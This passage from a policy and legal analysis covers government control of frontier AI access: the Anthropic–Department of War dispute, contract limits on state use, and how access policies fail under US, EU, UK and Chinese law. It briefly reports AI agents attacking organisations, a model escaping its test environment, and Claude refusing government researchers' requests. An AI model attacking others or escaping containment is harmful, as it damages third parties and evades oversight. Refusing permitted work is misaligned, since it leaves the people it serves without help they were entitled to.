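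A statute could answer much of this criticism without ending the review. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote by Congress to overturn the decision. Congress would also have to decide which models the law covers and how long a review can last. Passing a statute would take time, but the administration could publish its existing framework immediately.

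### What refusing would cost

The scheme is voluntary in the sense that the order contains no penalty for a developer that declines a review. De Mooy notes that an executive order cannot create such a penalty unless a law authorizes it. But a developer deciding whether to refuse also has to consider what the government might do under other laws.

Suppose that each day of delay before a launch costs a developer a fixed amount. A day of shutdown after the launch costs k times as much, because customers have already built on the model. Agreeing to a preview like OpenAI's costs 13 days of delay. Refusing costs nothing if the government does not respond, but it might lead to an order that takes the model offline for D days. On average, refusing costs more than agreeing if the chance of such an order is greater than:

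13 / (k × D)

| Length of shutdown | A shutdown day costs the same as a day of delay | A shutdown day costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days, as with Fable 5 | 68% | 23% |
| 90 days | 14% | 5% |

If the developer expects a shutdown like Fable 5's, and a day of shutdown harms it no more than a day of delay, it should agree only if it thinks an order is very likely. But nobody at Anthropic could have known on 12 June that the suspension would last 19 days. A cautious developer would plan for a longer and more disruptive shutdown, in which case even a 1-in-20 chance of an order makes agreeing the better choice.

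The calculation leaves out some consequences of refusing and of agreeing. A developer that refuses could also face the criminal charges that Lutnick threatened in June, or lose government contracts. Agreeing exposes the developer to what the Congressional Research Service calls "more probing questions" about its model's architecture and training data. But the developer also earns some money from the first customers during a preview, and it can advertise that it completed the review.

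OpenAI's behaviour is mixed evidence of government pressure. It was working with the administration before the letter to Anthropic, so fear of a similar letter cannot explain everything it did. But it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after the government showed what it could do to a rival, and it made clear that it disliked the arrangement.

The government's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic in June may also have encouraged cooperation. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber while Anthropic was still under export controls. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the new version scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. OpenAI also announced expanded partnerships with organisations in seven other countries and the EU. Axios could not establish why the government allowed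 this. Another developer could reasonably conclude that good relations with officials mattered at least as much as test scores, although one benchmark does not prove that the models were equally dangerous.

The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a developer that declined a review, released a covered model and suffered no retaliation. The government could make refusing less risky by promising in writing not to use export controls against a developer merely for declining. The most recent announcement contains no such promise. On 3 December officials and the companies that had signed a separate White House accord set deadlines for internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

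## When a government wants wider use than the policy allows

In March 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to widen access to its models, three months before the Commerce Department's letter forced the company to cut access. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits. Two courts have since examined this dispute, so its facts are better established than those of the June order.

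### How the dispute began

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's rules for the department were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control.

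At first the department accepted both limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and the department demanded the right to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept both limits.

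Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

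Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

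Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that needed to phase it out six months to do so. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page risk assessment by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also the department's negotiator. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

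### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged one designation in the California court and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
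| Who can pose a risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| What did the court decide? | On 27 August it struck down the designation | On 25 September it upheld the designation, 2–1 |

By August the department had dropped its main argument in the California case, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new version before using it. The department still argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company would do this.

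The D.C. Circuit took a broader view of risk. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again. This is the government's best argument, because Claude's trained refusals could block an order in the field without anyone at Anthropic acting. But every developer trains its models, so the same argument would apply to Anthropic's rivals.

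The court's examples were also weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The California order seems to describe the same incidents. The order says the researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. It also says an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

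The two courts can both be right about the laws, which use different definitions, but not about the department's motive. In his ultimatum, Hegseth demanded a contract term and did not ask Anthropic to stop talking to the press, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Michael wrote in his assessment that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in public. The department's lawyers also told Judge Lin that the department feared tampering regardless of its rights under the contract, so accepting the term might not have satisfied it.

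The refusal probably started the conflict, and the public criticism probably made the punishment broader. A disagreement about weapons does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

### Where the case stands in December 2026

The California court's injunction still blocks the designation under § 3252 and most agencies' enforcement of Trump's ban. The other designation, under FASCSA, remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement. Mondaq's article adds that contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

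On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

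Courts rarely grant such requests, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that this one will succeed because the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. The full court had apparently not ruled on the request by early December.

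The department has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview of 20 November in which Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in the court record. He may have meant older terms that Anthropic had offered to drop, but a contractor who relied on the interview would misunderstand the dispute.

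Other parts of the government still work with the company. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. CNA lists Anthropic among the companies that met officials on 3 December about the White House accord.

### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI announced a deal with the department on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He had just lost the department's business to a rival, so his description is not reliable evidence of what the safety layer does.

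The department's own policy gives a better idea of the terms. On 9 January Hegseth had instructed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. If OpenAI's contract follows that instruction, it can prohibit little, if anything, that the law permits. OpenAI's limits would then depend mainly on technical safeguards and existing law, while Anthropic's depended on the contract alone.

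| Basis of the limit | What it can prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | Uses that the law allows but the developer does not | The developer may never learn of a breach |
| Technical safeguards | Requests that the system recognises as forbidden | They may block a legitimate order, or miss a forbidden task split into harmless steps |
| Existing law | Only what is already illegal | The government may change the law or reinterpret it |

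A promise to obey the law would not have addressed Amodei's concern about surveillance, because he objected to uses that may be legal. Technical safeguards could address it, but only if the developer decides what they block and the customer cannot switch them off. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

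### Making "any lawful use" a general rule

The government has also tried to extend the principle beyond the Department of War. Around the time of the designation, it proposed contract terms that would give it unrestricted use of all the AI tools it buys. In July, a law firm wrote on Mondaq that the terms were still a proposal and could take effect in late summer or early autumn. A developer should check the terms' current status before negotiating with any agency.

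Trump needed no such consultation to issue National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June. Its aim, as quoted in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), is to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". The memorandum directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. Like other presidential memoranda, it binds agencies until a president revokes or replaces it.

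NSPM-11 also covers these agencies' subcontractors. A developer could therefore lose business with a firm that builds Claude or a similar model into software for the military, even if the developer has no government contract of its own.

*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) explains how a government can turn a preference into a requirement through its purchases. An agency may begin by giving bidders extra credit for accepting a term. Once most bidders accept it, the agency can make it a condition of bidding. The Department of Energy already has an AI clause on political neutrality that applies to subcontractors at every level. A clause on lawful use could spread the same way, and small developers would have little power to resist it.

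### Should a supplier be able to limit a government?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The democratic argument is strong, since Americans can vote out a president but not the head of a company. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders cannot be sure what their tools will do if a mission depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

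However, a contractual limit binds a government only if the government agrees to it, and Judge Lin's order leaves the department free to buy from another supplier. This argument is weaker if no other supplier is good enough. If one company had the only model that could protect a country's power grid, that company's access policy would in effect be public policy, and the legislature should set the limits.

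Leaving the matter to existing law has its own democratic weakness. Government lawyers, not voters, usually decide whether a particular search or strike is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not review their decision for years, if ever. A supplier can reasonably want more protection than that, particularly where the law is older than the technology.

Thayer, who argues the other side, agrees with Anthropic that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". But selling a product with limits is different from declining to sell, because the customer may build its operations around the product and discover the limits later. The developer should therefore state every limit before the sale and give the customer time to leave. Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms from the start, and it offered to help the government move off its product.

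A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can refuse to buy, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets it designate the supplier a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company could now become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. The example is a fair test of the ruling, even if it sounds extreme, because the supplier's reasons do not matter under the ruling.

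The most practical objection is that Anthropic's limits may not have restrained anyone. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms, so an official could have broken them without the company finding out.

But most officials try to follow the contracts their department has signed, and a written limit gives inspectors and whistleblowers a standard to cite. The department also fought hard to remove these two limits, which suggests it expected them to matter.

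Building the limits into the model would make them harder to evade, but could endanger soldiers. A false alarm that annoys a programmer could kill someone if it disables a defence system during an attack. For most military uses, a contractual limit with an independent check is safer.

### Drafting a limit for a state customer

A developer that wants such a limit has four decisions to make, and the Anthropic dispute shows what can go wrong with each.

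In a clause that forbids "mass surveillance", the term could mean reading everyone's email or buying location data about one city. The clause should describe the forbidden act clearly enough for an official to recognise it, and state whether the ban includes acts that are otherwise legal.

A government and a developer can disagree about who interprets the policy. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He later cited this as evidence that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. A developer may have meant such an offer as flexibility, but to a commander it sounds like having to ask a company for permission during a battle.

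A government will rarely let a developer read classified requests, but an inspector with the right clearance can check them. Claude Gov already gives each request a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. The inspector could use scores like these to choose which requests to examine.

If the only remedy for a breach is to end the contract, the developer will hesitate to use it over a small breach, and the customer will fear losing the model without warning. The contract should provide milder remedies to try first.

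Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, and Heron's developer wants the contract to rule out mass surveillance of the country's own population. The table gives a weak and a strong version of that clause.

| Decision | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | "The ministry will not use Heron for mass domestic surveillance." | "The ministry will not use Heron to combine personal data on more than 1,000 people in this country within 30 days to infer their movements, contacts or beliefs, unless a judge has approved the search. This includes data that the ministry has bought lawfully." |
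| Interpretation | "The developer may approve exceptions." | "During an operation the ministry interprets this clause and needs no permission from the developer. Afterwards, either side may refer a dispute to three people with security clearance, who will decide within 30 days. Each side appoints one, and those two appoint the third." |
| Visibility | None | "The ministry will log every task that uses personal data on more than 100 people. Each quarter its inspector general will check 600 of these tasks at random and tell the developer how many broke this clause, but not what they contained." |
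| Remedy | "The developer may end this agreement." | "After a confirmed breach, the ministry will stop the use within 7 days and delete the results. If it does not, the developer may withhold new versions of Heron, but will support the installed version for 180 days." |

The strong version logs tasks well below the limit of 1,000 people, because otherwise an official could avoid the check by splitting a large search into small ones. The 180 days match the time the Department of War gave its own offices to remove Anthropic's products.

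The inspection can miss breaches. If the inspector finds none among 600 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5 per cent (3/600, by the rule used earlier for Heron's test results), which would mean up to 100 breaches in a quarter with 20,000 logged tasks. The inspector should therefore also examine every task with a high risk score.

The clause depends on accurate logs and on an inspector who can report problems without being fired. It would work poorly where the government can dismiss inspectors at will. A developer that cannot trust the checks should consider not selling to that ministry.

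Even the strong version might not protect a US supplier from being designated a supply-chain risk, because under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the power to withhold new versions could count as such a risk. The developer could give up that power to reassure the ministry, but then the ministry could ignore the panel's decisions and keep getting new versions of Heron.

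## Working out how the policy fails in each jurisdiction

American customers lost access to Fable 5 in June because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign customers. The company could have found this weakness before any order arrived if it had done a jurisdictional failure analysis. This is a list, made in advance, of the ways an access policy can fail in each jurisdiction, whom each failure affects and how the developer will respond.

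No standards body appears to have published a method under this name. The closest model is failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure and manufacturers now use widely. Engineers go through a machine part by part and record how each part can fail, what the effects would be, and how they would notice. A developer can go through its legal connections to each jurisdiction in the same way.

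### Listing the ties and the powers

The developer starts with its ties to each state, meaning the facts that give that state some power over the service. The times in the table are rough estimates for a large hosted model.

| Tie | Example | Time to separate what the tie affects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's seat | A US company must obey a US order about a customer in Peru | Years, because the company would have to move |
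| Servers | A German court can reach a data centre in Frankfurt | Hours, if other servers have room |
| Cloud partner | A state orders a reseller to stop offering the model | Hours or days, depending on the contract |
| User's location | A market ban covers everyone in Spain | Minutes |
| User's nationality | A US order covers a French citizen in Boston | Days or weeks |
| Customer's owner | A rule covers an Irish firm with a parent in Shenzhen | Hours for owners on file, weeks for the rest |
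| Staff | An order bars a Canadian engineer from the weights | Hours, using personnel records |

Next, the developer lists the six powers a state can use: cutting access, requiring a licence, compelling the developer to give the state itself access, demanding documents, imposing a fine, and barring the model from the state's market. Pairing these with the seven ties gives 42 combinations for each state, but the developer can quickly cross out most of them. For example, a state can do little to a developer that has no staff, servers or customers there.

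For each remaining pair the developer estimates four things:

- **Who is affected:** the number of users, and any who perform essential work.
- **Notice:** the time between learning of the order and having to obey it.
- **Separation time:** how long the developer needs to tell the affected users from everyone else, and to block only them.
- **Fallback:** what the affected users can use instead, and whether the same order would remove that too.

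### The separation-time rule

The June case suggests a simple rule. If separating the affected users takes longer than the order allows, everyone loses access.

Suppose a service has 10,000 users, of whom 30 per cent are foreign persons under US law. The government orders the developer to block the foreign persons within 1.5 hours, but the developer needs 72 hours to work out who they are. It has to shut off the whole service at the deadline and can readmit the other 7,000 users only 70.5 hours later. If U is the number of users, f the share the order covers, S the separation time and N the notice, the needless loss is:

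U × (1 − f) × (S − N) = 10,000 × 0.7 × 70.5 = 493,500 user-hours

The formula leaves out the 3,000 foreign users, even if the order is unwise, because they would have lost access anyway. It also assumes that the order lasts at least 72 hours. In June the letter took effect at once, and Anthropic still had no separate service for Americans when the government lifted the controls 18 days later.

The developer can reduce the loss in several ways.

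| Change | Needless loss in user-hours |
|---|---|
| None | 493,500 |
| The government allows 24 hours instead of 1.5 | 336,000 |
| The developer has already verified 4,000 of the 7,000 permitted users | 211,500 |
| The developer can separate users in 24 hours | 157,500 |
| The developer can separate users in 1 hour | 0 |

A fast separation is useful only if it is accurate. If it misses 2 per cent of the foreign users, 60 people keep access in breach of the order, and a company can face civil penalties under US export law even if it did not know it was breaking the rules. The separation time therefore has to include any checks the developer's lawyers would require. The developer should also ask officials what error rate they would tolerate, because if they would accept no errors, only a full shutdown would comply.

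Checking passports in advance would shorten the separation time but intrude heavily on privacy. A less intrusive option is for the developer to keep a list of organisations whose identity and country it has already confirmed. With the list ready, the developer could propose on the first day of an order to keep serving those organisations, including their foreign employees. The government accepted an arrangement like this for Mythos 5 on 26 June, after two weeks of talks.

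### The European Union

The EU gained its strongest powers over frontier models on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to a Commission guide, the rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Because the rules depend on the market, a restriction would affect an American student in Paris but not a French citizen in New York.

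The European Commission can demand documents and information, but must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request, according to its *Article 91* page. It can also take stronger measures, according to its *Article 93* page. It may request that a provider comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a serious systemic risk revealed by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

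Before requesting a measure, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider can use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce the risk (Article 93, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu). But the AI Office does not have to hold one, so the provider cannot count on it for advance notice of a measure.

The Commission's conduct so far is a better guide. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations, a spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously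 mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents.

Even then, the Commission's next step was to ask OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, on 6 November, about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the first actions are always requests for information. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could start in December or January. A developer could reasonably plan for at least four weeks' notice of an EU restriction, while preparing for less in an emergency.

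The developer can separate users by location within minutes, so an EU restriction should not affect users outside the EU. Multinational customers are the main difficulty. For example, a German company may run its agents on a server in Ohio, and the developer would need legal advice on whether that counts as supplying the EU market.

The EU can also become involved before a model has any customers. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the AI Act applies if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The official was answering some lawyers' view that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. On the official's reading, the place where a model does damage is another tie to a jurisdiction, and customer records will not show it. The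 developer should add it to its list of ties for the internal-use stage of its deployment plan.

Some EU bans cover one capability instead of a whole model. On 2 December the EU banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban. A developer that can disable one capability in a given territory can comply without withdrawing the model, though it has strong reason to disable this one worldwide.

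### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to stop a release. Other UK laws affect access to models indirectly.

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to make internet providers block a service that breaks the Act. The Act covers services where users share or search for content, so it could apply to some chat products but probably not to a plain API. Because Ofcom needs a court order, the developer usually gets some notice, although the court can make an interim order sooner.

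The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue technical capability notices, which can require a telecommunications operator to maintain the means of handing over users' data. The operator must not reveal that it has received a notice. The Act defines "telecommunications operator" broadly, but it is unclear how far the definition covers AI services. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new UK users, two weeks after newspapers reported that it had received a notice. Apple could restrict the change to one country because it knew which accounts were British. An AI developer in the same position might have to withdraw a privacy feature without being able to tell customers why.

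Britain also has export controls. Ministers can restrict transfers of technology from the UK, and they can tell an individual exporter that it needs a licence because of a suspected military use, much as the US Commerce Department does with an is-informed letter. These powers matter to a developer that keeps weights on British servers or employs researchers in London.

For most British users, the greater risk comes from the US government. They lost access to Fable 5 in June without any action by a British authority, and no British court could have restored it.

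### China

According to Lawfare, every public-facing AI service in China must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, so this requirement directly affects few of their customers.

China's new limits on its own models abroad will affect many more people. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would ban some exports altogether, such as models trained on the state's "core data", and require a licence for others. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a licence would be needed for the weights and other core technology of a model that passes any one of three thresholds:

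- 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached this.
- Two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had passed this, including Kimi K3.
- A place in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety or another measure. The draft does not name a ranking, and different rankings often disagree.

According to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the size and ranking thresholds apply to models trained on "important data". But the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) treats training data as a separate ground for control, so a developer should not assume that a very large model is exempt because it wasn't trained on such data.

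The mode of access makes a large difference. The table follows the commerce ministry's own explanation, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How a restricted model would reach a foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | No export licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| The Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | Export; an automatic licence may be available |
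| A foreign customer's servers | Export; needs a licence |
| New open-weight release | Export; an automatic licence may be available |
| Weights already public | No export licence |

The Chinese draft controls a model's weights but not its answers. This is nearly the reverse of the American theory in June, when Commerce treated answering a foreigner's prompt as exporting the model. A foreign company could therefore find it legally simpler to use the newest Chinese model through an API than to install it on its own servers, although the Chinese developer could still cut off the API. Weights the company has already downloaded are safer than either option.

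Developers had months of warning about the licensing rules. Earlier in the year, Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported, citing Reuters, that the ministry had spent a month discussing possible curbs with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

But one requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final rules arrive, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies beforehand, including transfers already under way. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warned on 20 November that it was still unclear which activities companies must register.

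Registration appears quick so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a 22 October report, from a social media account of China's state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released weights and licensed their technology abroad. The ministry has a good reason to process two famous companies quickly, so a smaller developer should allow more time.

### A list for Heron

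Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, is headquartered in the United States and has 5 million customers worldwide. Its older model is called Wren. The developer might draw up the following list.

| Failure | Who is affected | Notice | Separation time | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US bars foreign persons from using Heron | All 5 million customers | None | 3 weeks | Wren, unless the order covers it |
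| The US bars foreign staff from the weights | 90 of 400 engineers | None | 2 hours | The other 310, if every repair team includes some of them |
| The US requires a licence for weights held abroad | 800,000 customers served from Mumbai | None | 6 hours | Slower service from Virginia |
| The EU restricts Heron | 1 million customers in the EU | 4 weeks | 1 hour | Wren |
| A UK court blocks the chat product | 300,000 UK customers | 2 weeks | None; internet providers do the blocking | The API |
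| China refuses a licence for the next version of an open-weight model that the developer keeps for emergencies | Nobody at first | Months | None | The version it has already downloaded |

The third row is still relevant because the Trump administration stopped enforcing the January 2025 rule on model weights but did not remove it. National Law Review points out that the regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models and a presumption of denial outside a short list of allied countries. Commerce could begin enforcing the rule again without writing a new one.

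In three rows, the separation time is longer than the notice. The developer can shorten the outage for its Mumbai customers by keeping spare capacity in Virginia, and it can give every repair team enough US staff to keep working. The first row is much worse because it affects everyone for weeks, so the developer should spend most of its preparation budget on it, even if it thinks an EU restriction is more likely.

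### When obeying one law breaks another

A response that satisfies one government may be illegal under another's law. Suppose the US bars foreign persons from using Heron, and the developer has 40 employees in London, five of them American. If the developer blocks the other 35, it may comply with the US rule but break UK law.

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, race includes nationality, so the other 35 could claim direct discrimination. The Act lets employers treat nationalities differently when British law or a minister requires it, but a US order doesn't qualify. Blocking the whole London office is legally safer because it would obey the order without treating British and American staff differently, though five people would lose a tool they could have used.

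A policy that restricts access by citizenship can also break US law. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents when hiring or firing. Export law does not treat these people as foreign persons, so an employer can comply with both sets of rules if it applies export restrictions only to people who are foreign persons under export law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers, for example by demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

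Privacy law limits what the developer can collect to prepare for an order. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member state law, so a US order does not qualify. The developer could argue that it has a legitimate interest in recording users' nationality, but it would have to show that the record is necessary and that users' rights do not outweigh its interest. That would be hard to do for millions of chatbot users before any order exists.

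Demands for documents can also conflict with the law in a developer's home country. In August, China's Justice Ministry found that the EU's foreign subsidies investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com involved improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen government bulletin. If the AI Office demanded documents from a Chinese AI developer, the developer could face a fine in Europe for refusing and legal trouble in China for complying. An American developer could have the same problem if the Commission asked for test results that the US government had classified.

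The developer should ask lawyers in the other affected countries whether each planned response would be legal there. If the developer cannot comply with two duties at once, it can ask one of the governments for an exemption, which is easier to get before a crisis than during one.

### Foreign customers and the "switch"

At the G7 summit in Evian in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". National Law Review reports that he meant damage to American AI companies as well as to the economies that build on their models. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" that non-US users were treated differently. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the order had confirmed European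 fears of a kill switch and strengthened the case for technological independence.

Newsday (2026) reported that Macron had pleaded with the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He also planned to build up French capacity, which WOKV called an insurance policy. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that cutting off foreigners' access was becoming normal practice, and called for more European autonomy. One 18-day suspension is limited evidence of that, but customers have to plan for another without knowing whether it will happen.

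National Law Review's examples support its claim that US restrictions arrive instantly, but not its claim that lifting them takes a lawsuit. In April 2025 the government sent Nvidia a private letter that stopped it from selling H20 chips to China without a licence, then reversed its position in July. The government also lifted the controls on Fable 5 without a court order. A court was needed in only one of the listed cases, to undo part of the action against Anthropic's government business. A foreign customer could therefore plan for a suspension of three weeks to three months.

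The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) advises businesses to review their supplier contracts and contingency plans. A contract can require the developer to give notice and refunds, but it cannot make the developer disobey its government, so the customer also needs another model to switch to.

A second American supplier protects against a technical fault or an order against one company, but less well against a change in US policy. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance per year of a government suspension. If the suspensions were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05). If half of all suspensions covered both companies, that chance would be at least 2.5 per cent, ten times as high.

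Few suppliers are based outside the United States and China. National Law Review reports that the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and describes the French company Mistral as the only developer from any other country that observers consistently place near the frontier. A weaker model may still be good enough for some tasks. A hospital that uses Fable 5 to summarise patient letters could probably manage with Mistral for a month, but a security firm that uses it to find obscure software flaws might not.

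Chinese open-weight models are the most capable fallback that the United States cannot switch off. US government testers judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. The legal risks of using such models depend on how the customer runs them. If a French aerospace supplier sent design data subject to US export controls to an API in Hangzhou, it would be exporting that data to China. Running downloaded weights on its own servers in Toulouse would avoid that transfer, though its contracts with governments or defence firms may still forbid Chinese software.

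China's draft export controls add uncertainty about future versions of Chinese open-weight models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes this uncertainty for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A company that already has the weights keeps them, but it may have to wait for improvements and security fixes.

National Law Review also questions whether national AI projects reduce dependence on foreign models, because many of them adapt American or Chinese ones. For example, Singapore moved its main model, SEA-LION, to Qwen, a Chinese base model. But the article overstates this dependence by treating such projects as no more independent than their foreign base. Singapore can keep running and modifying the weights it has already downloaded, even if China stops publishing new ones. It depends on China for further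 improvements, so a cutoff would set it back gradually rather than overnight.

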